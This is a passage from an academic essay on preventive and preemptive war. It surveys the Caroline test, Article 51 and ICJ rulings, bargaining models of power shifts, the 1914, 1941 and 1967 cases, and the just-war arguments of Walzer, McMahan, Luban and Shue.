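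Unlike the other critics, Green compares the formula with what states have done and said since 1945. He concludes that the formula is not itself customary law today, but that lawyers would understand self-defence less well without it. That seems right, although some parts of the formula have more support elsewhere than others. The International Court of Justice has called necessity and proportionality well established in customary law, without relying on Webster, but it has never endorsed his standard of urgency.

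### Whether Article 51 permits anticipation

A can rely on the formula only if the Charter allows self-defence before an attack lands. That depends on whether "inherent right" or "if an armed attack occurs" carries more weight in Article 51.

Gill and Ducheine (2013), in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, use the Charter's drafting history to support the argument from the word "inherent". They explain that Article 51 was added late in the negotiations because Latin American states wanted to protect their mutual defence agreements. The drafters did not set out to redesign self-defence, so any claim that the Charter narrowed the older right needs clear evidence.

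Defenders of the strict reading can reply that the drafters' reference to an attack that "occurs" is evidence for their reading, since the drafters could have left it out. Supporters of anticipation argue that the older right covered imminent attacks, relying on the Caroline correspondence and on the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals, which both cited Webster's test. The doubts about the Caroline therefore also weaken the supporters' reading of Article 51.

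Supporters of the strict reading also make practical arguments for it. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* names Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among them. They worry that a looser reading would replace a clear rule with a vague one, let states bypass the Security Council while it still has time to act, and encourage the race to strike first that Gentili's "just fear" invited.

Opponents of a ban on all anticipatory force reply that no state able to stop a first blow will wait for it. Even Brownlie concedes that a state may sometimes use force against an apparently offensive operation before it has become an attack. A ban would also not remove prediction from self-defence. After B has bombed A once, A needs to use force only if it expects B to strike again, although by then B has shown what it is willing to do.

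### What the International Court of Justice left open

The Court's first major opportunity to resolve the dispute came in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States, partly for supporting the contras, the rebels fighting its government. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador. It had accepted the Court's jurisdiction on a condition that prevented the judges from applying the Charter directly, so they decided the case under customary law.

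Both sides can find support in the judgment. The Court said that Article 51 makes sense only if a "natural" or "inherent" right of self-defence already exists in custom, which supports the view that the older right survived. But it added that the Charter had "confirmed and influenced" the present content of that right, so the right may have changed since Webster's time. The Court also said that a state acting in individual self-defence must have been "the victim of an armed attack". Read alone, that sentence would rule out the midnight raid, but the judges had just declined to take a view on imminent attacks.

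The International Court of Justice held that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands across a border and they do enough damage, but not if it merely gives rebels weapons or logistical support. By that standard, the United States had not attacked Canada in 1837. It had not sent the men to Navy Island, and its government was trying, without much success, to stop them.

The question of anticipatory self-defence came up again in 2005, in Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo. Ugandan troops had entered the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998 and advanced far beyond the border. Uganda claimed self-defence against rebel raids but insisted it was not responding to an anticipated attack. The judges therefore declined once more to say whether a state may act against an imminent attack.

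The Court went further on prevention. Uganda's high command had listed five aims for the operation, including denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory and guarding against "irresponsible threats of invasion". Only one of the five concerned anything that had already happened, and the Court described Uganda's stated security needs as "essentially preventative". It held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits, and that a concerned state has other options, including the Security Council. Under this ruling, State A could not easily defend the raid on the factory. The legality of the midnight raid remains open, because the Court did not say whether Article 51 allows force against an attack that is about to begin.

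The judges found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was behind the rebel raids on Uganda. They saw no need to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces, a question close to the one Webster and Ashburton debated.

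## Why states in decline consider war now rather than later

After the Congo ruling, A would have little hope of persuading the International Court of Justice that bombing B's factory was self-defence. Governments in A's position have often wanted to fight anyway, and political scientists have tried to explain why. A is stronger than B today but expects to be weaker in three years, so its ministers compare a war now with what they would have to accept later.

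### The preventive motivation

Levy's 1987 paper, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, calls A's incentive to fight the preventive motivation and treats it as the link between a shift in power and a war. B's growth has no effect until A's leaders notice it and fear what will follow. They may expect B to demand more each year while A has less to bargain with, or they may expect a later war on worse terms. The motivation depends on how fast and how far A expects to fall behind, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how good its chance is of winning now with bearable losses. Only relative strength counts, so a state whose army is growing can still have the motivation if its rival's army is growing faster.

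Levy writes of a preventive motive rather than a "preventive war" because wars usually have several causes and the label names only one. Historians who use the label must also decide how strong the motive has to be before it applies. Levy gives the example of Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, which followed a large Egyptian purchase of Czech arms. Israel might not have attacked without the fear of a stronger Egypt, but the war also required other causes.

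Other scholars define prevention more broadly than Levy, who limits it to responses to a loss of relative military power. Jonathan Renshon, who studies the psychology of such decisions, counts any action leaders take to forestall a grave threat to national security, including a loss of status or prestige. The historian Paul Schroeder keeps the "better now than later" reasoning but adds another threat, a breakdown of international order. He argues that some states have fought mainly to restore that order and only secondarily to weaken an opponent. Levy objects that these definitions group too many different things together. He seems right if the aim is to explain wars, since a government that fears losing prestige and one that fears a new railway on its border are likely to act under different conditions.

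Levy counts covert action as an alternative to preventive war, so A could act on the preventive motivation without starting a preventive war, for example by sending agents to burn down the factory. The theory can therefore help explain why a state sabotages its rival, but it does not determine how to classify the sabotage.

### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, describes the same situation in terms of windows, which are periods when a state's relative strength is falling or about to fall. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack, and a window of vulnerability is a growing exposure to attack. State A may have both at once, if it could defeat state B this year but could not defend itself against B in five years.

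Some windows last for years because they come from economic growth or a long military build-up. Others last for days or weeks. In August 1914 Germany could mobilise about a month faster than Russia, an advantage it would lose once Russia caught up. Windows can also come from diplomacy. In 1956 Israel had a rare chance to fight Egypt with Britain and France on its side.

Windows can lead to war even when nobody decides to start one. A government that expects to decline fears an unwanted war less, because the alternative also looks worse, so it takes bigger risks in a crisis. It also has less time to negotiate. Van Evera adds that such governments often use a crisis as a test. In July 1914, German officials argued that Russia's reaction to an attack on Serbia would be a "touchstone" of whether Russia meant war in the future. They reasoned that if Russia fought, it would have fought later anyway.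 This reasoning is poor, because a state that fights when its friend is attacked might otherwise have stayed at peace. Vattel's demand for securities has a similar flaw, since he took a refusal made out of fear as proof of bad intentions.

A declining state's motive for preventive war can also give its rising rival a motive for preemption. If B knows that A is tempted to attack before the factory opens, B has a reason to strike first as soon as a crisis begins. General Nicholas Janushkevich later said that Russia had mobilised in 1914 partly because its leaders knew that Germany wanted a war before the Russian arms programme was complete.

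### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and property, so there should be some division of whatever A and B are quarrelling about that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that such a division exists even when power is shifting. But B cannot bind itself to keep to the division once it is stronger, because no court or police force can hold it to its word. This inability, called the commitment problem, is why A and B cannot make a deal.

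A simple model shows when decline leads to war. Suppose A and B are disputing a province that yields a prize worth 1 every year. Both value next year's prize at *d* times this year's, where *d* is between 0 and 1, so holding the province forever is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today. If A fights now, it wins the whole prize forever with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. After the factory opens, A's chance of winning falls to *q*. A war costs A a total of *c* and B a total of *r*.

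War now is therefore worth this much to A:

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*

To find the most that peace can be worth, begin with this year, when B can let A have the entire prize, worth 1. From next year B has the option of fighting, which would bring it (1 − *q*)/(1 − *d*) − *r*, and it will not settle for less than that. A can get at most what is left, *q*/(1 − *d*) + *r*, and it has to discount that by a year. So peace is worth at most:

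1 + *d*[*q*/(1 − *d*) + *r*]

A prefers war if the first amount is larger than the second. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) sets the limit this way, building on Fearon's model.

If *d* is 0.9, holding the prize forever is worth 10. If *p* is 0.7, war now is worth 7 − *c* to A, and the result depends on how far A's chances of winning will fall.

| A's chance of winning later | Most that peace can be worth to A | When war pays for A |
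|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.6 | 6.4 + 0.9*r* | When *c* + 0.9*r* is below 0.6 |
| *q* = 0.3 | 3.7 + 0.9*r* | When *c* + 0.9*r* is below 3.3 |

Suppose each side would lose 1 by fighting, so that *c* + 0.9*r* is 1.9 and war now is worth 6 to A. If A's chance of winning will fall only to 0.6, B can offer a peace worth up to 7.3, and A has no need to fight. If it will fall to 0.3, A attacks, because the best peace B can credibly offer is worth only 4.6.

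This leaves both sides worse off. B expects only 2 from the war, which destroys a fifth of the prize's value. If they could agree to split the province 70 to 30 permanently, A would get 7 and B would get 3. But after the factory opens, B could get 6 by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 3. A can foresee this, so it has little trust in B's promise to keep to the split.

Powell's limit assumes the best case for A, in which A receives everything the two sides save by not fighting later. In Fearon's version, B makes the demands and keeps those savings, so after the shift A gets only what it could have won by fighting. With war costs of 1 each, peace when *q* is 0.6 is then worth at most 5.5 to A, which is less than 6, so even the smaller decline leads to war. A rising state that intends to drive the hardest possible bargain later is therefore more likely to be attacked now.

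### Why sudden, large shifts are the dangerous ones

In Powell's general version of the result, bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount the two sides gain by not fighting, so the speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning still falls from 0.7 to 0.3, but in four yearly steps of 0.1, and war still costs each side 1. A peaceful division is now just possible. A could keep the whole prize for the first four years and 40 per cent of it from then on, and neither side would do better by fighting in any year. When the same fall happens in one year, B has only that year to compensate A.

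Levy adds practical reasons to fear a rapid shift in power. Leaders cannot know how far a rival will rise, so they often judge by how fast it is rising. A rapid shift also leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or reach an understanding. He is particularly interested in jumps across a military threshold, of which the nuclear threshold is the clearest example. Such a jump may come from a new technology, an arms purchase or a single piece of construction. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian Railway would let Russia bring far more force to East Asia.

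The result also depends on how much leaders care about the future. If *d* is only 0.5, and A's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.3, A gains from war now only when *c* + 0.5*r* is below 0.1. An impatient government gives little weight to the years when it will be weak. Levy suggests that elected leaders may be impatient because they would face the political consequences of a war now but could leave the consequences of delay to their successors.

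Fearon points out that in his model A fears the peace it will have to accept when B is stronger, rather than an attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over countries that needed oil. A war fought for this reason is much harder to present as self-defence, which requires an attack of some sort.

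Fearon's model also explains war without ill will. Both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and would like to avoid a war, but A still attacks because B will have an incentive to ask for more. Grotius and Vattel, by contrast, looked for evidence that the growing neighbour intended harm. Fearon does not deny that real governments worry about intentions. Levy thinks a preventive response is more likely when leaders expect the rival to exploit its strength, for instance because of an old rivalry or a territorial dispute.

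If A fears B's new strength, B may be safer giving some of it up. B might build a smaller factory, or let A have one. Fearon notes that in the age of the balance of power, European states that gained territory were expected to let others gain too, which reduced the incentive to attack them. Concessions from A to B can make matters worse. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it believed Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. The two countries then fought a destructive war that both had wanted to avoid.

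Powell shows that preemption also involves a commitment problem. If A leaves its bombers on the ground at midnight, it gives B the advantage of striking first at dawn. A's chance of winning then falls within hours, which in the model is another large and sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been big enough to rule out every peaceful bargain. He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible deals, so that other disagreements are more likely to end in war.

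All of this assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, which fits a war of conquest much better than a raid on a factory that B can rebuild. Levy likewise argues that if the target of a limited strike can recover within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. In the model, A would suffer the losses of war in exchange for a few years of the prize, and would face the same choice again when the new factory was nearly ready.

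### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

In 1914 Russia was expanding its army and modernising its railways, and expected to finish by 1917. According to Levy, German generals were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. In July General Moltke, the chief of staff, warned that Germany would "never hit it again so well as we do now". Early in 1918 Bethmann-Hollweg, who had been chancellor in 1914, agreed that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". He recalled the military's claim that war was "still possible without defeat, but not in two years!"

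The commitment problem fits this case well. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austria-Hungary feared would break up its multinational empire. Fearon suggests that Russia might have wished to promise restraint to avoid a war, but that nobody could have enforced the promise. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to apply more pressure, and Austria would have had to accept it.

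He still doubts that preventive reasoning caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. They also dismissed Russian warnings as bluster, since a bluffing state would have said the same things. Fear of decline made Berlin more willing to take a serious risk, and misjudging Russia's resolve helped turn that risk into a war. This claim is more modest than Bethmann-Hollweg's, but it better explains why Germany spent part of July hoping for a diplomatic victory.

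Japan's fear in 1941 had more to do with supplies. It was short of vital resources and could not keep up with American economic power. Dale Copeland, as summarised by Levy, argues that Japan chose war because restrictive trade policies threatened to cut it off from the materials it needed. On 3 September Admiral Osami Nagano, the naval chief of staff, said, "we are getting weaker. By contrast, the enemy is getting stronger." He thought Japan still had a chance of winning. Van Evera adds that Japanese leaders doubted the value of any agreement with the United States because they expected the Americans to break it when Japan was weaker.

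States that are already the weaker side rarely start preventive wars. Levy treats Japan as an important exception, but the model can account for it. If A has only a 30 per cent chance of winning now and will soon have none, and *d* is still 0.9, A does better by fighting now whenever *c* + 0.9*r* is below 2. A poor chance can be worth taking if the alternative is to depend entirely on the other side. Levy also cites psychological experiments in which people refuse a gamble when they stand to gain but accept one to avoid a near-certain loss. If leaders behave the same way, those who are sure their country is declining will take risks that are not justified under the model.

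Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, reject the premise that Japan was in decline, describing Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states. They object that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that such states will keep the peace and wait for their power to grow. One answer is that a state can rise for years and then expect to reach a peak. Hitler told his generals in 1939 that the favourable circumstances would not last another two or three years. But this answer also shows how easy the theory is to protect, because a historian who can choose the measure of power and the years to compare can describe almost any state that starts a war as declining.

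### How often states preempt and how often they prevent

Preemptive wars are rare. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars since 1815 and found three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He added that preemption alone would not have caused any of them.

Van Evera disputes Reiter's list of preemptive wars. He accepts the wars of 1914 and 1967, leaves out China's intervention, and adds Germany's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries in 1940 and probably the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Both scholars include 1914 but disagree about which acts were preemptive. Reiter counts Germany's mobilisation, while Van Evera counts Russia's mobilisation and Germany's attack on Belgium. The Norwegian case shows how much depends on evidence of motive, since the Nuremberg judges decided that Germany had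 not invaded to forestall an Allied landing. Van Evera also thinks Reiter gives too little weight to a motive that helped cause three major wars in 180 years, but both lists are short.

Preventive motives turn up far more often than preemptive ones. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Van Evera finds preventive motives in most of the wars he surveys, from Frederick the Great's attack on Austria in 1740 to the American attack on Iraq in 1991. He writes that windows of opportunity or vulnerability, real or imagined, arguably led to nine major wars since 1756. An essay published by the Carnegie Council explains part of the difference. Most countries that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively, so prevention will look common to anyone who goes by the attackers' reasons.

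A list of wars cannot show how often decline leads to war, because it leaves out the declines that ended peacefully. A government trying to judge how dangerous its rival's growth is would need to count those cases too.

### Why most declines do not end in war

Randall Schweller observes in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that shifts in power have led to war only sometimes. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a war, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from building nuclear weapons. Schweller argues that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, but that no democracy has ever started one.

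Levy, in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), considers this claim too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant than other states. The American record in the early Cold War supports the weaker claim. President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", according to *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005). In 1953, however, a presidential study group warned that time was working against the United States and recommended a more aggressive policy that it admitted would carry "a substantial risk of general war". American leaders considered the argument seriously but did not start a war.

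Leaders also misjudge the trends. Van Evera thinks that large windows are rare and that governments often imagine or exaggerate them. In 1870 the Prussian chief of staff wanted to fight before French army reforms took effect, while the French war minister wanted to fight before Prussia improved its rifles. At least one was probably wrong about the overall trend, because two states cannot both be losing ground to each other by the same measure, though both can believe they are if they look at different weapons or years. In Fearon's model A and B know the exact values of *p* and *q*, but real ministers have to guess them, often on the advice of officers who want a war.

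Bismarck several times blocked his generals' demands for a preventive war, which he compared to "suicide for fear of death", although he fought Austria in 1866 partly because its army reforms were unfinished. The German military gradually gained influence after he left office in 1890, but civilian leaders still rejected its requests for preventive war in 1905, 1909 and 1912. The predicted disaster had not arrived by 1914, when the same argument helped take Germany to war.

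A declining state can also protect itself by forming alliances, buying arms or trying to revive its economy. Allies are easier to find in a world with several great powers than in one with two, which is one reason Levy expects preventive war to be more likely when there are only two. But in 1987 Levy argued that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for their long-term security, because alliances are often short-lived and depend on other countries' politics. Alliances also don't stop the rival from growing. Economic revival can address the decline, but it takes years, so it is of little use against a factory that will open soon. After Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt, Israel failed to get the weapons it wanted from France and the United States, which increased the pressure it felt to attack in 1956.

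Waiting makes most sense when the decline looks temporary. In the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's military advantage to pass, and Levy considers this the critical reason it appeased Hitler to gain time. Britain and France did not use force when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936. Scott Silverstone attributes this partly to a fear that even a successful war would divide their own people and lead to a peace settlement that others saw as illegitimate. Levy finds the argument important but wants more evidence for it. Many people have since argued that Britain and France should have fought in 1936, because three years later they had to fight a rearmed Germany.

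## Walzer's sufficient threat and the moral case for waiting

A government that would gain by fighting early still has to justify killing people who have not attacked it. The American philosopher Michael Walzer takes up this problem in "Anticipations", the fifth chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He imagines a spectrum of first strikes that runs from Webster's emergency, which he compares to throwing up your arms just before a blow lands, to preventive war against a remote danger.

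Walzer finds Webster's test of little use. Hardly anyone would deny a state the right to defend itself by reflex at the last moment, and governments that expect a war often have days or weeks to argue about whether to start it. People also tend to side with the victim of a coming attack well before the victim's need to defend itself becomes instant and overwhelming. Walzer therefore starts from preventive war and works back towards Webster's test, looking for the point at which a first strike becomes defensible.

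### The case for war over the balance of power

Eighteenth-century statesmen defended preventive war as a way to stop any one state from dominating Europe. Walzer reconstructs their argument in two steps. First, the balance of power protects the liberties of Europe, so it is worth some sacrifice to defend. Second, fighting before the balance tips requires much less sacrifice than fighting later. On this view, a state that waits will still have to fight unless it gives up its liberty, and the war will be larger and the odds worse. Levy uses similar reasoning to explain wars rather than to justify them, as these statesmen did.

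One reply to the argument for preventive war also judges by consequences but reaches the opposite conclusion. Power is always shifting, so if every government accepted the argument, they would fight what Edmund Burke called "innumerable and fruitless wars". They would do better to wait until a strong neighbour abused its strength. Walzer finds this plausible, but he doubts that anyone could settle the matter by weighing consequences. That would require knowing which wars each policy would cause and which it would prevent, and nobody can observe both policies over the same period.

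Walzer himself objects that a state that has merely grown has not threatened anyone. Power can grow through trade or inheritance, without any plan to harm the neighbours. He therefore rejects even Vattel's cautious argument about the Spanish succession. The Spanish had their own reasons for inviting a French prince, and Britain could have allied itself more closely with Austria and waited to see what Louis did.

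Walzer also considers the people a preventive war would kill. Bombing B's fuelled bombers kills airmen who are about to attack A, whereas bombing the half-built factory kills guards and builders who have done nothing to threaten A. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he writes that a state that fights preventively will always face the charge of making war on soldiers engaged in "entirely legitimate" activities.

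### Three conditions for a sufficient threat

Walzer argues that a state may strike first when it faces what he calls a sufficient threat. A threat is sufficient if the enemy has a manifest intent to injure the state, if the enemy's active preparations make that intent a real danger, and if waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer says more about what does not show intent or preparation than about what does. Boasts, insults and provocations are not threats, and even a small act of violence may mean that the enemy wants to keep the quarrel small. Alliances, mobilisations, troop movements and blockades count in some circumstances and not in others. Vattel counted a ruler's past ambition against him, but Walzer asks for signs of present hostility. He describes the relevant period as one in which a state can still make choices but already feels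 constrained, without saying how close the attack must be.

This test is looser than Webster's, because A may take time to deliberate and need not show that B is about to attack. Suppose B has not ordered a raid, but has moved its bombers to airfields near the border, and its president has announced that he means to destroy A. Suppose also that A can keep its air defences fully manned for only two more weeks. A first strike by A would fail Webster's test but probably pass Walzer's.

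The raid on the factory fails both. B has threatened nobody, a building site is at most ordinary arms-race preparation, and A has three years to try something else. If B's president began to make threats, A would have evidence of intent, but still none of active preparation or of a need to act now.

Walzer also offers a shorter formula, under which states may use force in the face of threats of war when holding back "would seriously risk their territorial integrity or political independence". He admits that a word like "seriously" leaves a lot to judgement. A government that quoted this formula without his three conditions could defend many of the wars he wants to rule out.

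### The Six-Day War

Walzer's main example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. The crisis began in mid-May, when Soviet officials spread a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. On 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began a large build-up in Sinai. Four days later it expelled the UN force from Sinai and the Gaza Strip. On 22 May President Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port, to Israeli ships. A week later he said that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Jordan then put its army under Egyptian command in case of war, as Syria had already agreed to do. Iraq announced on 4 June that it was joining them, and Israel attacked the next day.

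Intent is the hardest condition to apply, because Walzer himself thinks that Egypt probably did not intend to start the war. Israel captured Egyptian plans to invade the Negev desert, but he suspects that Egypt had drawn them up for a counter-attack or a later date. Other evidence is mixed. The historian Michael Oren reports that Egypt's military chief planned an air attack for late May and that Nasser called it off. Menachem Begin, a minister in the Israeli government that decided to strike, said in 1982 that Egypt's troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack.

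Walzer avoids the difficulty by looking for an intent to endanger Israel rather than to invade it that week. Nasser often declared such an intent, and Walzer claims that his military moves "served no other, more limited goal". But Walzer also says that Nasser would have considered it a great victory to keep the straits closed and his army on the border without a war, which seems very much like a more limited goal. A better defence of Walzer's verdict is that this outcome would have left Israel open to attack whenever Nasser chose.

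The evidence of active preparation is much stronger. Egypt had a large army in Sinai, no UN troops in its way, and allies who had agreed to fight. The closure of the straits was already harming Israel. Other states had recognised the straits as an international waterway after the war of 1956, and Israel had repeatedly said it would treat their closure as a cause for war. One could therefore argue that the war began on 22 May. Walzer resists this because Israel's cabinet was still debating whether to fight, and because he thinks whoever starts the killing must always justify it.

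Waiting hurt Israel because it could match Egypt's forces on the border only by calling up reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long. Egypt's soldiers were long-serving regulars who could stay there indefinitely. Israel's leaders wanted a diplomatic settlement, but Western governments would not put pressure on Egypt, and each day of talks seemed to leave Israel more isolated.

So whether Israel met the third condition depended partly on its own military system. A country with a large standing army would have had to give diplomacy longer, even if Egypt had done the same things. Walzer accepts this. Israel's opportunity to act was therefore shrinking, as it is for a state that fights preventively. In Walzer's view, the difference is that Nasser had deliberately put Israel in danger, whereas a neighbour that is growing stronger may not intend to harm anyone.

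The Israeli public was terrified. People stripped the food shops, and workers dug thousands of graves in the military cemeteries. Unlike Gentili, Walzer says that fear alone gives no right to attack, but he considers this a just fear because the danger was real and Nasser intended it. He calls the strike a clear case of legitimate anticipation. "Clear" seems too strong given such mixed evidence of intent, but the example shows that his test can allow a first strike against an enemy who probably had no immediate plan to attack.

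### What imminence is for

Walzer gives up the requirement that an attack be imminent, so it matters what purpose that requirement served. Philosophers have suggested that imminence shows that force is necessary, makes the threat certain enough, marks the point at which the target has become liable to attack, or works as a rule that keeps wars rare. We can test these suggestions by imagining an attack that is certain but distant. Suppose A has obtained B's signed war plan, which orders an attack in three years, when the factory opens, and suppose, unrealistically, that A can be certain B will carry it out.

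The link between imminence and necessity is easiest to see within a single country. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, Jeff McMahan explains that the law expects people to report a distant threat to the police, but lets them use force when the danger is too close for the police to help. The police can also fail for other reasons. In McMahan's example, an illness will soon paralyse you temporarily, and an old enemy has a detailed plan to kill you while you cannot move. He persuades the police that you are deluded, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him now, before the attack is imminent, because you will have no defence later.

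Courts have often been stricter than this. McMahan describes women who killed their violent husbands while the men slept, because they reasonably believed that their lives would soon be in danger. Courts conceded that the belief was reasonable but refused to accept that the women had acted in self-defence.

If A has B's war plan, whether a strike is necessary depends on what else A could do in the next three years. Like Gray, Steven Lee argues in *Preventive Intervention* (2007) that a state facing a distant danger usually has alternatives to war. A is therefore unlikely to need to attack, but it might. If B refuses to talk, nobody will ally with A, and the factory will be out of reach once it opens, A must attack soon or give up its best defence. In that case, if imminence matters only as a sign of necessity, A is permitted to bomb the factory.

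Imminence might instead matter because near events are easier to predict. Ezekiel Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, takes this idea furthest and proposes to replace time with certainty. He would call a strike preemptive if the threat is highly certain and preventive if it is not. His two cases concern a state that must strike immediately if it is to repel an attack:

| | Chance of attack | When it would come | Vergara's verdict |
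|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely but near | 5 per cent | In three days | The state may not strike |
| Likely but distant | 95 per cent | In ten years | The state may strike |

Vergara thinks that most writers would give the opposite answers because they have what the philosopher Derek Parfit called a bias towards the near. People often care less about the distant future, although the only good reason to discount it is that it is less certain. On this view, A may act on B's war plan, because the attack is certain to come and the three-year delay makes no difference.

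Vergara's case of the unlikely attack is unfair to the people he criticises. A 5 per cent chance of an attack in three days is not an imminent attack, and Webster, who asked for a "clear and absolute necessity", would have rejected a strike on that evidence. The distant case is harder to answer, but only because Vergara stipulates a 95 per cent chance of attack. He concedes that such knowledge may be impossible to get and leaves open how certain a state must be. Under his definitions, a strike could also be called preemptive when the danger is ten years away, which would make the word less useful.

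A state can also go wrong by adding up probabilities over time. In *Preventive War* (2004), an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, David Luban supposes that an attack counts as "imminent" once its probability passes 80 per cent. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of attacking in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − 0.9ᴺ. This passes 80 per cent after a little more than 15 years, so a planner could call the rival an imminent attacker even though it will probably stay peaceful this year and next. Luban replies that the figure mostly reflects the chance that circumstances will change. A state needs evidence about its rival's present character and intentions.

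McMahan doubts that imminence can be only a matter of evidence. Suppose doctors find that a five-year-old has a rare combination of genes that gives its bearers a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. Perhaps society may lock the child away, but it would treat him unjustly and owe him compensation, because he has done nothing wrong. In McMahan's terms, he is not liable to the harm, meaning he has done nothing to lose his ordinary protection against it.

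Lee makes a similar argument for replacing imminence with incipience, meaning that the attacker has begun to put its intention into action. He borrows the idea from the lawyer Yoram Dinstein. As Lee explains in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Dinstein's "incipient armed attack" requires a state to commit itself in an apparently irrevocable way. In domestic law, a person must take some step towards a crime before a court can convict them of attempting it. Lee thinks this requirement provides evidence and also gives people a chance to change their minds. By stipulation, B will not change its mind, but it may not have begun its attack. That depends on whether building the factory counts as the first step, which Lee's standard does not clearly settle.

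McMahan accepts that a target must be liable but thinks it can become liable much earlier. The enemy in the paralysis case made himself liable by planning the murder. A state can also make itself liable by committing a lesser offence that helps to bring about a later attack. McMahan thinks one can defend Israel's 1967 strike this way. Closing the straits violated Israel's rights. War would have been a disproportionate response to the closure alone, but it may have been proportionate to the closure together with the threat of an attack. If so, Israel would not need to show that Nasser was about to invade.

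By the same reasoning, B's war plan could make its ministers liable. It is much harder to argue that the people A's bombs would kill are liable. Soldiers leave the army and others replace them, so many of those now guarding the factory will have left before B attacks, and some of the pilots who will carry out the attack may still be at school. McMahan raises this problem himself and concludes that a preventive war can be just in principle but will very rarely be justifiable in practice.

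The test of imminence has more to do with starting a war than with fighting one. Once a war has begun, soldiers do not have to apply the test to each person they attack. In *War as Self-Defense*, McMahan (2004) discusses David Rodin's observation that soldiers in a defensive war may attack enemies who are asleep or retreating.

### A rule against striking first

Luban defends waiting by considering what would happen if every state were allowed to strike early, because he judges a moral rule by how things would go if states mostly followed it. He revives the argument, which Walzer had set aside, that such a rule would make wars frequent. He agrees that nobody can calculate the consequences precisely, but thinks the twentieth century provides enough evidence of what happens when states treat war as ordinary policy.

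A general permission for preventive war does badly by this standard. Luban points out that it would allow many more wars, including attacks by India and Pakistan on each other. It would also apply where judgement is least reliable, because sensible people disagree about distant threats, frightened people reason badly about them, and nobody can find out once a preventive war has started whether the threat would have materialised. Dishonest governments would also abuse the permission, but Luban gives this less weight because he thinks the rule would fail even if every government were sincere.

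He also argues that the permission, like Gentili's rule, would give rivals a reason to attack each other out of mutual fear. Henry Shue develops this point, which comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005). Where states generally refrain from striking first, state A can expect that state B will probably not attack, so waiting is safer for A, and B can reason the same way. Where striking first is normal, each has more to fear from waiting, and two states that would both prefer peace may fight.

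This argument handles an attack that is certain but distant better than the others do. Even if A is rightly certain that B will attack, a rule that let governments strike first whenever they were certain would also let those that were wrongly certain do so. A rule that requires visible signs of an attack is harder to misapply, because outsiders can check them. But under that rule, A must accept a worse war later so that other states will be safer. A government that had B's war plan would probably refuse, and it would not obviously be wrong to.

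Shue allows preemptive strikes only when the case for expecting an attack is compelling and waiting would be extremely harmful. If A could probably defeat B's raid after it began, A should wait, because an attack that looks imminent may never come.

### Proposals to permit some preventive wars

Luban makes an exception for rogue states, by which he means militaristic states that have an ideology favouring violence and a history of acting on it, and that are building the capacity to threaten others. His model is Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s. He thinks an attack by such a state can be close to inevitable even when it is years away, so the reason for allowing preemption also applies to prevention.

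Luban allows only the threatened state to use the exception, so even if Saddam Hussein had been building nuclear weapons for use against Iran or Israel, the United States could not have used that danger to justify invading Iraq in 2003. He also requires the danger to be an armed attack that would violate people's basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Luban says, Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor.

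Shue thinks this kind of exception is more dangerous than Luban recognises. An enemy already determined to attack gains no new motive when it learns it is a target, although it may panic and do something worse. But a government that had no such plan does gain a motive, and it cannot know whether it will be on next year's list of rogue states. Shue points out that vagueness can help a state deter others, because they will be careful not to cross a line they cannot see. A state that threatens preventive war, however, has to be precise, since every government that might be on the list has a reason to strike first.

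Shue gives the example of John Bolton, then a senior American official, who said in 2003 that Iraq's nuclear scientists were part of the justification for invading it. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons. He later set out conditions under which an early attack could be justified, but Byrne, in a review, calls them unrealisable.

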